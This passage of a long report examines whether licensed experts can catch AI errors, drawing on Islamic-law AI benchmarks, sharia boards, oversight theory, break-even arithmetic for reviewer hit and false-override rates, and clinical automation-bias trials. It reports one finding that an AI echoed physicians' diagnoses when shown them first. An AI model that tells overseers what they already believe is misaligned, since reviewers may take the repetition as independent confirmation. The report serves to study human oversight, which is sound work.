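al-Sharif makes this argument alongside the first. He denies that anyone can attribute a fatwa to an AI, and places the whole religious responsibility on the mufti. The second premise has wide support. Ashaari, Mohd Subri and colleagues (2026), in *Kerangka Fiqh bagi Kecerdasan Buatan dalam Islam*, reviewed 33 papers on AI from the Academy's 2025 session and found that most of the scholars deny it legal capacity. Islamic law holds a person responsible only if they have reason, free will and awareness of what they are doing, and these scholars do not think a machine has them. The matter isn't quite closed, because Resolution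 258 recommends a study of whether AI could have legal personality.

A well-known saying of the Prophet also supports the idea that the reasoning itself has value. A judge who reasons carefully earns two rewards for a right ruling and one for a wrong ruling, but the saying mentions no reward for a lucky guess.

*Fatwa Between the Mufti's Eligibility and the Chaos of Fatwa-Issuance* (Abouseif, 2018) sorts a mufti's qualifications into legal capacity, scholarship and personal character. Scholarship helps a mufti find mistakes. Some of the character requirements probably do too, since a patient person who admits ignorance should make a better checker. But al-Sharif also requires a mufti to be a Muslim. A non-Muslim professor who has studied the texts of one school of law for 30 years might catch more of an AI's mistakes about that school than most muftis would. She still could not issue a fatwa,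 because she lacks what the earlier discussion of licenses called standing to decide. The argument from error doesn't explain why she is excluded, so the requirement must rest on something else, presumably on who may speak for the religion and answer for what is said.

A believer might object that she asks a question to learn what God requires of her, and that if a chatbot correctly tells her how to make up a missed fast and she does it, she seems to lack nothing. Her fast may indeed be complete, but she cannot assess the evidence herself, and no person has considered her case and given a judgment she could follow in good faith. This reply seems fair, but it narrows the argument to what may be called a fatwa and leaves people free to learn from an AI as they would from a textbook. The Academy's wording also gives the objection some support. Under the 2006 resolution, a fatwa becomes religiously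 binding "once the proof is established for its validity", which seems to put more weight on the proof than on the person who found it.

The argument from validity is stricter than the argument from error in one respect. If a ruling needs someone's reasoning, a mufti who signs an AI's draft without working through it has not turned it into a fatwa, however good the software's record is. Al-Sharif accordingly forbids muftis to relay a ruling without understanding its context and effects. Checking only a sample, as the American Bar Association's committee sometimes allows, can be sensible if the purpose is to limit errors, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks each ruling needs its own reasoning. But a mufti who reasons conscientiously about a draft can still miss a mistake in it, and the fatwa would then be valid but wrong.

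So tests of accuracy are relevant only to the argument from error. A perfect score would refute that argument's first premise but would not affect the argument from validity.

### How often AI gets Islamic law wrong

Elmahjub and colleagues published results for nine models in February 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They wrote 718 questions from 38 legal texts, which span 1,200 years and seven schools of law, both Sunni and Shia. The models had to answer without searching the texts. Another AI graded the answers against reference answers that an expert in Islamic law had taken from the texts.

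GPT-5 did best, averaging 67.65 percent fully correct across 13 types of task. That average gives a type with five questions as much weight as one with 267. If every question counts equally, GPT-5 got about 77 percent right. Either way, it was wrong or incomplete often enough to support the first premise.

The pattern of mistakes matters more to a reviewer than the total. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5 correctly explained the reason behind a legal rule 83 percent of the time, but correctly listed the exact conditions for something, such as a valid contract, only 44 percent of the time. Six of the nine models also accepted false assumptions in more than 40 percent of the questions that contained them. One such question concerned a salam contract, in which a buyer pays now for goods to be delivered later. It asked for the eight conditions that Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi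 school, required such a contract to state. He required six, but Llama 4 Maverick listed eight. Its answer used familiar terms in a sensible order, so a scholar would have to remember the correct number or look it up to catch the error.

Scores are much higher in *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026), which tested 26 models between December 2025 and March 2026 on 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.8 percent across the Quran, reports about the Prophet, and law. On law alone it scored 89.1 percent, and GPT-5 scored 83.5. The format explains at least part of the gap, because picking the right answer out of four is easier than producing it, and guessing would get a quarter of the questions right. The legal questions also come from a single encyclopedia. Newer models have since replaced most of those in both tests and probably make fewer mistakes.

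There is much less evidence for the second premise, that a scholar is likely to notice a wrong answer. Abdelaal and colleagues used AI models to extract rulings from the encyclopedia and write the questions, then had a professor at Al-Azhar University in Cairo check 213 of the results. He rejected three for factual errors, two of which assigned a ruling to the wrong school, and asked for small changes to three more. This shows that a scholar can catch such errors, but not what share he caught, because nobody knows how many he missed. In the other study, two experts independently graded 140 AI answers with good but imperfect agreement (a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is complete agreement). They had the reference answers, which a mufti reviewing an AI's draft does not have. Neither benchmark measured how many of an AI's mistakes scholars catch without an answer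 key.

### When the schools of law disagree

An answer key is hard to write for Islamic law because the schools legitimately disagree. Sunni Muslims recognize four major schools as equally valid: the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali. Abdelaal and colleagues give the example of whether a man must say his five daily prayers with a congregation. The Shafi'i school considers this a duty of the community as a whole, the Maliki school recommends it, and the Hanbali school makes it a duty of each individual.

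Suppose an AI's draft reads "congregational prayer is an individual duty", and the reviewer is a Shafi'i scholar in Malaysia, where that school predominates. The draft states Hanbali law correctly but is bad guidance for most people who will ask him. A draft that said "the Shafi'i school holds that congregational prayer is an individual duty" would be false whichever school the reviewer followed. A reviewer who knows only his own school may reject a sound answer as a mistake. One who knows that the schools differ, but not exactly how, may approve a real mistake because he assumes some school holds that view. The Academy's requirement that muftis know where jurists agree and differ is therefore one qualification that directly affects whether they can detect errors.

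Abdelaal and colleagues included 800 questions with four correct answers, one from each school, to see which school the models favored. Gemini 3 Flash chose almost evenly. GPT-5.1 gave the Hanbali answer 35.6 percent of the time, but after correcting for testing 26 models, the researchers found a statistically significant preference only in Claude Opus 4.5. A reviewer would struggle to notice such a preference because each answer is defensible on its own and the pattern appears only across many answers.

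Fixing the school in advance makes the reviewer's task easier. Elmahjub and colleagues report that Malaysian scholars want AI systems to name the tradition they follow or to present answers from several sources. Al-Sharif tells muftis to keep to their own institution's approved method. The reviewer can then ask whether the draft is right by that method, and this question often has a definite answer. The benchmarks similarly test for the position of a particular jurist or book, so their scores are not error rates for fatwas. A fatwa applies the law to one person's circumstances, and two good muftis of the same school may disagree about what those circumstances require.

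### Sharia boards in Islamic finance

Islamic banks have dealt with some of these problems for decades. They have sharia boards, panels of scholars who decide whether a bank's products comply with Islamic law. At its 2025 session, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy resolved that a bank's management must not hold any authority that compromises the board members' independence. It also resolved that boards must follow the Academy's resolutions and avoid products it has prohibited (*Academy News Issue N57*, 2025).

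Arizona's insurance law has no equivalent rule on independence and has the insurer's own medical director review the denials. Despite the resolution, a sharia scholar who depends on the bank for income may still feel some pressure to approve a profitable product.

The second rule reduces disagreement, at least for banks that accept the Academy's authority. If an AI drafts a contract for a product that the Academy has prohibited, the reviewer can compare the draft with a published text instead of weighing four schools against each other. A careful bank employee who is not a mufti could often do the same. The scholar's training matters more for a new product that no resolution covers. But if the Academy gets something wrong, every board that follows it will approve the same mistake, and a reviewer who compares drafts with the resolutions will not catch it.

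## What must an overseer be able to do to catch AI errors?

Even a bank employee who only compares an AI's draft contract with a published sharia resolution needs the text of the resolution, time to read it, some idea of where such drafts go wrong, the authority to stop the contract, and a reason to make the effort. A physician or engineer who checks an AI's work needs much the same things, and a license provides only some of them.

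### What effective checking requires

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She must have causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. She must have epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognize a risk and what would reduce it. She must have self-control, which includes being able to keep her attention on the work. And she must have fitting intentions, which means wanting to do the job properly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides knowing into whether the relevant information is available, whether the overseer notices it, and whether she interprets it correctly. In practice, an overseer needs evidence, time, knowledge, power and motive.

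Whether an overseer has the evidence to catch an error depends mostly on whoever designs the software and the job. In a hypothetical case from Gaube and colleagues, an AI transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Poor audio garbles the transcript, especially if the applicant's first language is not English, and this can lower the score. A hiring manager who sees only the score can't notice the problem, however well she judges applicants. A warning about transcription errors would let her notice it, but having a credential would not give her that warning.

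*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that proper review is possible only if the number of outputs, multiplied by the time each one needs, does not exceed the time the reviewers have. A physician with 400 outputs to check in a four-hour morning has 36 seconds for each. If a proper review takes six minutes, she can do only 40. More expertise may not make up for the lack of time. The same paper cites evidence on patent examiners, whose promotions can reduce the hours they get for each application. After such a promotion, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less valid on average. The employer may not notice this kind of decline because it sees only the errors that reviewers catch, so its records look better when hurried reviewers catch fewer.

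A license contributes most to an overseer's knowledge. Sterz and colleagues expect expertise in the field to improve epistemic access and sometimes causal power, while training for the job of oversight can improve all four of their conditions. They base this on their reading of the literature, not on measurements. According to Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist who checks an AI's reading of head scans must be able to read the scans herself and know how the software tends to fail, for example when the patient moved or has had surgery. Her credentials are good evidence that she can read a scan, but they don't show that she knows this software's weaknesses.

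A license often gives its holder the formal power to refuse to sign, but whether refusing has any effect depends on the employer. Sterz and colleagues note that an overseer has no real power in a workplace that disregards her interventions by default.

The threat of losing a license motivates an overseer, but not always to look for errors. If she must file a report whenever she overrides the AI but not when she agrees with it, she may accept outputs she doubts. Her other duties may also conflict with checking. A hiring manager whose task is to invite the strongest candidates has a reason not to search thoroughly for unfair scores.

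Sterz and colleagues also conclude that a person who lacks power, knowledge or self-control with regard to a risk is not morally responsible for reducing it. A law can still make her sign, and a licensing board can still punish her, but signing without time or evidence doesn't make her morally responsible.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

An overseer who meets all these conditions will still make mistakes, of two kinds. She can let a wrong output through, and she can reject a right one. Whether her review does any good depends on three numbers:

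- the AI error rate, *p*, which is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them
- the hit rate, *h*, which is the share of those wrong outputs that she catches
- the false override rate, *f*, which is the share of the AI's correct outputs that she rejects or changes for the worse

Suppose that she corrects every error she catches, and that every wrong override creates a new error. Review then reduces the number of errors only if

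p × h > (1 − p) × f

If an AI gets 5 percent of 1,000 outputs wrong, an overseer with a hit rate of 60 percent and a false override rate of 4 percent will correct 30 of the 50 errors but spoil 38 of the 950 correct outputs. That leaves 58 errors, 8 more than the AI made alone.

She catches most of the errors and leaves 96 percent of the correct outputs alone, but there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so she has 19 times as many chances to do damage as to help. To correct as many errors as she introduces, her hit rate must be 19 times her false override rate. If the AI error rate falls to 1 percent, it must be 99 times as high. The table shows what happens when she checks 1,000 outputs from AIs with different error rates, with her skill unchanged.

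| AI error rate | Errors before review | Removed | Added | Errors after review | Hit rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 36 | 76 | 9 × false override rate |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 38 | 58 | 19 × false override rate |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | about 40 | about 44 | 99 × false override rate |

At 1 percent, even someone who caught every error would have to spoil fewer than about one correct output in 99.

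People can have much higher false override rates than 4 percent. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed pairs of photographs to 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces. Each volunteer saw 12 pairs. Nine showed different people whom a commercial face recognition algorithm could mistake for one person, and three were correct matches. The volunteers caught about 79 percent of the hardest wrong matches, but they also rejected 33 percent of the correct ones, counting "not sure" as a rejection. At those rates, review would reduce errors only if more than roughly 30 percent of the algorithm's matches were wrong. The 33 percent figure overstates the problem for ordinary use, because the researchers chose the correct matches that the algorithm scored as least similar, and seeing so many mismatched pairs may have made the volunteers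 suspicious.

Larger bodies of evidence fit the arithmetic. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarizes a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. Where people were more accurate than the AI, the combination usually beat both. Where the AI was more accurate, adding a person usually gave worse results than leaving it alone. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests why people override good advice: they underestimate the AI, trust human judgment more, and feel that they ought to contribute something. A physician whose job is to review may well feel odd about agreeing 200 times in a row. (How often experts make the opposite mistake and accept bad advice is a separate question.)

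### When the errors differ in cost

The calculation so far treats every error as equally bad, which is seldom true. A needless delay is often cheaper than a missed error. Review then does more good than harm if

p × h × (cost of a missed error) > (1 − p) × f × (cost of a wrong override)

In the example with 50 errors, the overseer removes 30 and adds 38, so review reduces total harm if a missed error does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a wrong override. Suppose the AI checks drug doses, and a missed error does ten times the harm of making a patient wait. If each delay counts as one unit of harm, the total without review is 500 units. With review, the 20 remaining errors add up to 200 units and the 38 delays to 38, for a total of 238. Review raises the number of errors from 50 to 58 but cuts the harm by more than half. Even at an AI error rate of 1 percent, where the same overseer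 more than quadruples the errors, the harm falls from 100 units to about 80.

This is probably the best argument for having a fallible person check a very accurate machine, but it depends on wrong overrides doing little harm. If an AI correctly flags bleeding in the brain and the radiologist overrules it, the bleed goes undiagnosed. A rule-maker therefore has to ask, for each kind of output, what happens when the overseer is wrong.

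*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a condition for when review is worth its cost. Let *r* be the share of outputs that are still wrong after review, *c* the cost of reviewing one output, and *L* the loss from one error. In this report's notation, review is worthwhile only if the AI error rate p > r + c/L. If a review costs $20, an error costs $1,000 and 2 percent of outputs are still wrong afterward, the AI error rate must be above 4 percent. The paper recommends measuring how often reviewers accept the machine's errors and how often they change outputs that were right. None of the rules compared earlier sets a limit for either rate.

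The effort that goes into a review also affects the share of errors it catches. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked drafts written by another AI. It caught 32 percent of planted defects when it could look up one fact, 48 percent when it could look up three, and all of them when it could look up nine. People may behave differently, but they too are unlikely to catch a false statement they never look up.

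### Doing the task and checking it

Suppose a physician diagnoses 90 percent of cases correctly and checks an AI that gets 95 percent right. If she always uses her own diagnosis, 1,000 cases will end with 100 errors instead of the AI's 50. To improve on the AI, she must be able to tell which of them is right when they disagree. That takes some knowledge of medicine and a sense of where she herself is likely to go wrong.

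In a small pilot study of forecasting, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), general cognitive ability predicted how accurate people were alone, but not who did well with an AI. Curiosity, intellectual humility and the ability to take another's perspective mattered more. Some of the groups had only nine people, so this is weak evidence. The choice of check also matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw an AI that wrote software. They missed defects that caused no visible failure but still felt confident, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault.

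In one physics study, the experts' own answers were sometimes wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists, who also supplied the answers. A leading expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web, solved 49 of the 50. Its score was initially lower because several more of its answers did not match the specialists' solutions. When the researchers went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in those solutions. The corrected solutions showed that Astra had been right in every one of these cases.

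If the specialists' first answers had been final, they would have replaced a correct AI answer with a wrong one in each of these cases. The AI made only one real error in 50 problems, so a single wrong override would cancel the benefit of catching it. These overrides would have come from the people who set the problems, and it is hard to think of a better credential for checking an answer. A doctorate in physics would mean much less, since Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50.

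The successful approach was to treat the disagreement as a reason to examine both answers again. This took more of the specialists' time, and it worked partly because each problem had a definite answer. A physician who disagrees with an AI about whether a patient needs surgery can reexamine both opinions and still not know which is right.

### Errors that the expert and the AI share

People usually recheck an answer because the expert and the AI disagree. If both make the same mistake, nothing prompts anyone to look again. In the physics test, if a specialist's solution had contained the same error as Astra's answer, Astra's answer would have been marked correct. Some of the specialists had used AI tools to help with their solutions, which makes a shared error somewhat more likely.

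Shared errors can reduce the hit rate of a very good professional. The physician who is right 90 percent of the time will know the right answer in about 45 of the 50 cases that the AI gets wrong, if her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. But if both tend to get the same difficult cases wrong, she might make the AI's mistake in 25 of the 50. She could then catch at most half of its errors, although she is still right in about 90 percent of all cases. An examination that measures only her overall accuracy won't distinguish these two situations.

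An overseer may make the same errors as an AI, partly because AI systems often learn from experts' judgments. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an experiment in which students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or not. When only 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1 percent of the cancerous ones. Majority votes among seven students missed slightly more, because most of the students tended toward the same error. The researchers warn that an AI trained on such labels can acquire the same tendency. A person who checks that AI may then be inclined to miss the same cells.

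Adding another licensed reviewer may help less than expected, because reviewers' errors can overlap. In a cancer-diagnosis experiment, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people working without AI were right 67.8 percent of the time on average. Majority votes raised this to 70.5 percent, but would have reached 75.6 percent if people's errors had been independent. AI help during the task made their remaining errors more varied, so the amount of overlap can change.

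A less accurate reviewer can be a better checker than a more accurate one if her errors differ from the AI's. People who compare faces, for example, can use scars and tattoos that an algorithm may ignore. Someone who is less accurate than the algorithm overall could still catch an error that a second, better algorithm would repeat.

### A reviewer qualified for last year's model

The hit rate depends on which errors an AI makes, so it can change when the AI does. Edakoth and colleagues tested four face recognition algorithms of comparable accuracy. At the strictest setting, the share of wrong matches that volunteers missed varied nearly twofold across the algorithms. A stricter setting produces fewer wrong matches, but the faces in those that remain look more alike. Volunteers missed under 10 percent of wrong matches at the loosest setting and over 20 percent at the strictest.

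In physics, too, some of the weaker models' errors would have been obvious to an expert, such as using five-dimensional formulas in a four-dimensional problem. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 of the 50 problems with web access, made subtler errors, including a wrong conclusion about how fast an infinite series converges. An expert who had learned to catch the weaker models' mistakes would have had less practice catching errors like that.

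A better model can therefore weaken the case for review in two ways. It makes fewer errors, so an overseer needs a higher hit rate to justify the review, and the errors that remain may be the ones she finds hardest to catch. Suppose the overseer who caught 30 of 50 errors gets a new model that makes only ten. If all ten resemble the 20 she used to miss, her hit rate drops from 60 percent to zero, even though she is as skilled as before.

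She will also see fewer failures to keep her alert. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people overseeing an AI agent resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small. However, the students in the blood-cell experiment raised fewer false alarms when cancerous cells were rare, so an overseer of a better model might wrongly override it less often. It is hard to predict whether that would offset her lower hit rate.

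When a hospital updates its AI software, a physician's medical license remains valid, and so, at least on paper, does any earlier test of her ability to check the old version. But someone has to test her on the new model's mistakes to know whether she can still catch errors.

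## How often do licensed experts accept wrong AI advice in experiments?

Several teams have directly tested whether practicing clinicians catch an AI's mistakes by showing them wrong advice. Some teams planted the errors, and others used errors the AI had made itself. Wrong advice usually lowered the clinicians' accuracy, but the size of the effect depends a good deal on the baseline the researchers used.

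### The Lahore trial

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences, and colleagues tested 44 registered physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on the capabilities of large language models (the technology behind chatbots), how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their output critically. This is more preparation for overseeing an AI than the American insurance laws require.

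Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional reference sources as much or as little as they liked. The researchers randomly gave 22 physicians the unaltered recommendations and the other 22 a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which version a participant had seen marked the answers. According to the trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, their top diagnosis and sensible next steps. Someone who named the wrong disease could therefore still earn some points.

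The physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy on the top diagnosis was 90.5 percent with unaltered advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because three of the flawed group's six cases contained no planted error. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 percent of participants in either group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors did not affect the rest, the physicians who consulted it lost about 40 points on a case with a planted error. These estimates are rough, because a physician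 who noticed one error may have started to distrust the good advice too.

The physicians in both groups had an AI, so the trial compares wrong advice with correct advice, or at least with advice that nobody had tampered with. The trial had no unassisted physicians, although the abstract of a talk, Qazi's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), describes the 14 points as a drop "relative to unassisted physicians".

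The trial's results don't show how similar physicians would have scored without any AI. If they would have scored 73 percent, the errors only deprived physicians of the help that good advice would have given, and their patients would be no worse off than before the hospital bought the software. If they would have scored 85 percent, the good advice achieved nothing and the errors did real damage. A hospital deciding whether to adopt an AI needs to know which is true. A hospital that has already adopted one and wants to know how much each error lowers physicians' scores can use the trial's comparison as it stands.

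The trial also doesn't show whether the 20 hours of training helped, because everyone had taken the course. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial by the same group with 60 licensed physicians, found a large benefit, which Qazi puts at 27.5 points and credits to AI training. Training may well teach physicians to get more out of an AI without teaching them to notice when it is wrong. The later trial, with 22 people in each group, is too small to show much about whether senior physicians resisted the errors better than junior ones.

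### A warning built from other models

Qazi's group then tried to reduce the harm from wrong advice. In its 2026 trial of 72 physicians, a warning cue built from three other AI models raised diagnostic scores by 7.6 points. The registered plan, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, was to give physicians AI advice that was wrong half the time, tell them how accurate the AI generally was, and show them a color-coded confidence signal for each case.

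The 7.6-point gain is a little over half of the 14 points that the earlier group lost, but the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. It is also hard to attribute the gain just to the signal for each case, because the plan combined that signal with general information.

If three other models detect possible errors, anyone who can see the color cue can tell that something may be wrong, and the physician's medical training matters for the next step, working out the right diagnosis. The cue will tend to fail when the other models share the mistake. A reassuring color next to a wrong answer might then leave the physician less suspicious than no color at all.

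### Wrong advice compared with no advice

An older experiment, published in the medical journal JAMA in December 2023 by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan, includes the comparison that the Lahore trial lacks. More than 450 clinicians took part, according to MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*. They included hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from more than a dozen states, Miliard reports in *JAMA research*. The clinicians diagnosed hospitalized patients from written cases, with predictions from an AI that reads medical images. For some cases, the predictions came from a systematically biased model.

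The biased predictions cut clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 points from their baseline without AI, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. When the AI also explained its predictions, the loss was about nine points. An ordinary model with explanations raised accuracy by just over four points. On these figures, an AI with explanations would still improve average accuracy if fewer than about three in ten of its predictions were biased. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice also pushed accuracy below the level reached without AI.

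The best-known trial from the following year is often cited in the same discussion, but it points to a different failing, in which physicians leave correct advice unused. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) planted no errors. They gave 50 physicians up to six written cases and let half of the physicians use GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent with conventional resources, an adjusted difference of two points (95 percent confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 30).

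*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. An overseer can defer too much to AI on one case and too little on the next, which an average score does not show.

Later trials found more benefit from pairing physicians with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a 2025 follow-up by Goh's team, in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient care tasks but took longer, and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In *From tool to teammate* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US-licensed physicians work with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Physicians scored 85 percent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 percent when it went second, against 75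 percent with conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87 percent, not significantly different from either AI-assisted group. Among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's opinion, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose afterward in 52 cases and fell in 12.

### What share of wrong advice gets through

A diagnostic score of 73 percent combines cases in which the advice was right with cases in which it was wrong, and it includes partial credit, so it doesn't measure how often clinicians caught the AI's errors. Two experiments report enough detail to calculate how many errors clinicians caught and how many of the AI's correct answers they changed to wrong ones. In both, the AI made the errors itself, without researchers planting them.

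In one experiment, forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each examined 200 knee MRI scans for a torn ligament, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without, two weeks apart. Their average accuracy rose from 87.2 percent without the AI to 96.4 percent with it. They still made 290 mistakes with the AI. In 132 of those, or 45.5 percent, the AI was wrong and the same clinician had read the same scan correctly without it. The researchers attributed these mistakes to automation bias.

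The 45.5 percent is a share of the mistakes that remained, not the share of wrong advice that clinicians accepted. The AI was wrong in about 9 percent of the 8,000 readings, and the clinicians still gave the right answer in two thirds of those. Clinicians who had been right without the AI changed to a wrong answer about 24 percent of the time when the AI's diagnosis was wrong.

Even the count of 132 changes, or 1.7 percent of all readings, is probably somewhat high. In another 0.8 percent, the clinician was wrong without the AI and right with it, even though the AI was wrong. The AI's diagnosis can hardly explain those changes. People who read a difficult scan twice in two weeks sometimes change their minds for no particular reason, and that may also explain some of the 132.

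All 20 clinicians interviewed afterward denied that the AI had misled them. The researchers had warned the clinicians that the AI's low-confidence diagnoses were unreliable and displayed its confidence on the screen, yet many of the harmful changes followed low-confidence diagnoses. The researchers estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis for the 16 riskiest scans would have cut the harmful changes by 41.7 percent but total mistakes by only 8.6 percent, since clinicians also get difficult scans wrong without the AI. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) has since taken up the idea of withholding an AI's weaker predictions.

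The other experiment used questions about skin disease. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recruited 46 physicians from 21 countries who see skin conditions in their work. The physicians answered each of 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the AI's choice with passages from the sources it cited. They judged whether each passage supported that choice and could then revise their answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

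In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of these (64.6 percent, confidence interval 51.0 to 78.4) and gave it up in the other 17. The table gives the results of both experiments in the terms of the previous section, calculated from the published counts and percentages.

| Per 1,000 AI outputs | Knee scans | Skin disease questions |
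|---|---|---|
| AI error rate | 9% | 12.5% |
| Hit rate | 67% | 34% |
| False override rate | 0.7% | 10% |
| Errors by the AI alone | 91 | 125 |
| Errors the clinicians removed | 61 | 42 |
| Errors the clinicians added | 6 | 91 |
| Errors after review | 36 | 174 |

Clinicians who reviewed the knee scans removed more than half of the AI's errors, while physicians who reviewed the skin questions increased errors by about 40 percent, even though they did much better with the AI than without it. Most of the added errors came from physicians who had the wrong answer, saw the AI's correct one, and kept their own. The clinicians reading knee scans almost never did that. This may be because their accuracy was closer to the AI's than the physicians' was. It may also be because their display included an estimate of how reliable each diagnosis was.

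The skin experiment also shows that automation bias may explain little of the problem. The AI gave 92 wrong answers, and physicians ended up with a wrong answer in 61 of those decisions. In 44 of the 61, they had already been wrong before they saw the AI's choice. Only in the other 17 did they abandon a correct answer after seeing the AI's. Warnings about overreliance would not have prevented the 44 errors, but knowing more dermatology would have. On the knee scans, by contrast, a little over half of the AI errors that clinicians missed were in readings they had got right alone.

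### Why clinicians follow wrong advice

Researchers offer several explanations for why a physician might accept a wrong diagnosis from an AI. The physician's behavior alone doesn't show which explanation applies, but the differences matter because they call for different remedies.

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. For numerical judgments, a simple ratio measures how far advice moves a person:

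weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI. The experts gave up correct judgments for wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7 percent, in line with the 6 to 11 percent in older medical studies. The AI's estimates influenced their final answers nearly as much as their own earlier estimates did. This influence can be expressed as a weight from zero, if an expert ignores the AI, to one, if she adopts its estimate. A pathologist who first estimates 40 percent, sees the AI's estimate of 60, and settles on 50 gives the AI a weight of 0.5.

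Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that moving about halfway toward advice is usually reasonable if the advice is well meant and independent of one's own view. Experts make a mistake when they move as far toward bad advice as toward good. So a large weight on advice doesn't by itself show that they reasoned badly.

The better test of anchoring is to vary whether clinicians see the AI's advice before or after making their own judgment. If judging first protects them, wrong advice should do more harm when they see it beforehand. Orson Xu and colleagues tested this with nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, and published the results in Nature Medicine in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's own department, Columbia DBMI, reports that physicians' accuracy in diagnosing skin conditions held steady even when the AI gave bad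 advice with a convincing rationale. But physicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view deferred to it more.

That seems to favor making the physician answer first, but Everett and colleagues found that physicians scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI went first. The two results are compatible because deferring to an AI raises the average score as long as the AI is usually right, as Everett's was. Letting the AI go first may therefore produce the best average score without catching the most errors.

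Everett and colleagues also found that the AI was more likely to repeat a physician's diagnoses if it saw them before giving its own. In a sample of cases, the AI's diagnoses included all three of the physician's 3 percent of the time when it answered first and 48 percent of the time when it saw the physician's answers first. A physician may take this repetition as confirmation.

Another explanation is that experts accept wrong advice to save effort. Checking takes time, and a plausible answer makes it tempting to stop. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes an influential review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who traced automation bias to how people divide their attention and found that they skip checks especially when they have a lot to do. If so, time pressure should make the problem worse, and in the pathology experiment it did. Experts under time pressure did not give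 up correct judgments more often, but they relied on the AI more, and their errors were larger when they did.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people checking facts online, who were not licensed experts, put in less effort when the AI was confident but still gave its predictions too little weight overall. On the knee scans, clinicians' average reading time fell from 14.0 to 9.4 seconds with the AI. They may have been careless, or they may have been responding sensibly to an AI that was right nine times in ten. To tell which, an experimenter would have to check whether clinicians saved less time on the scans where the AI was unsure.

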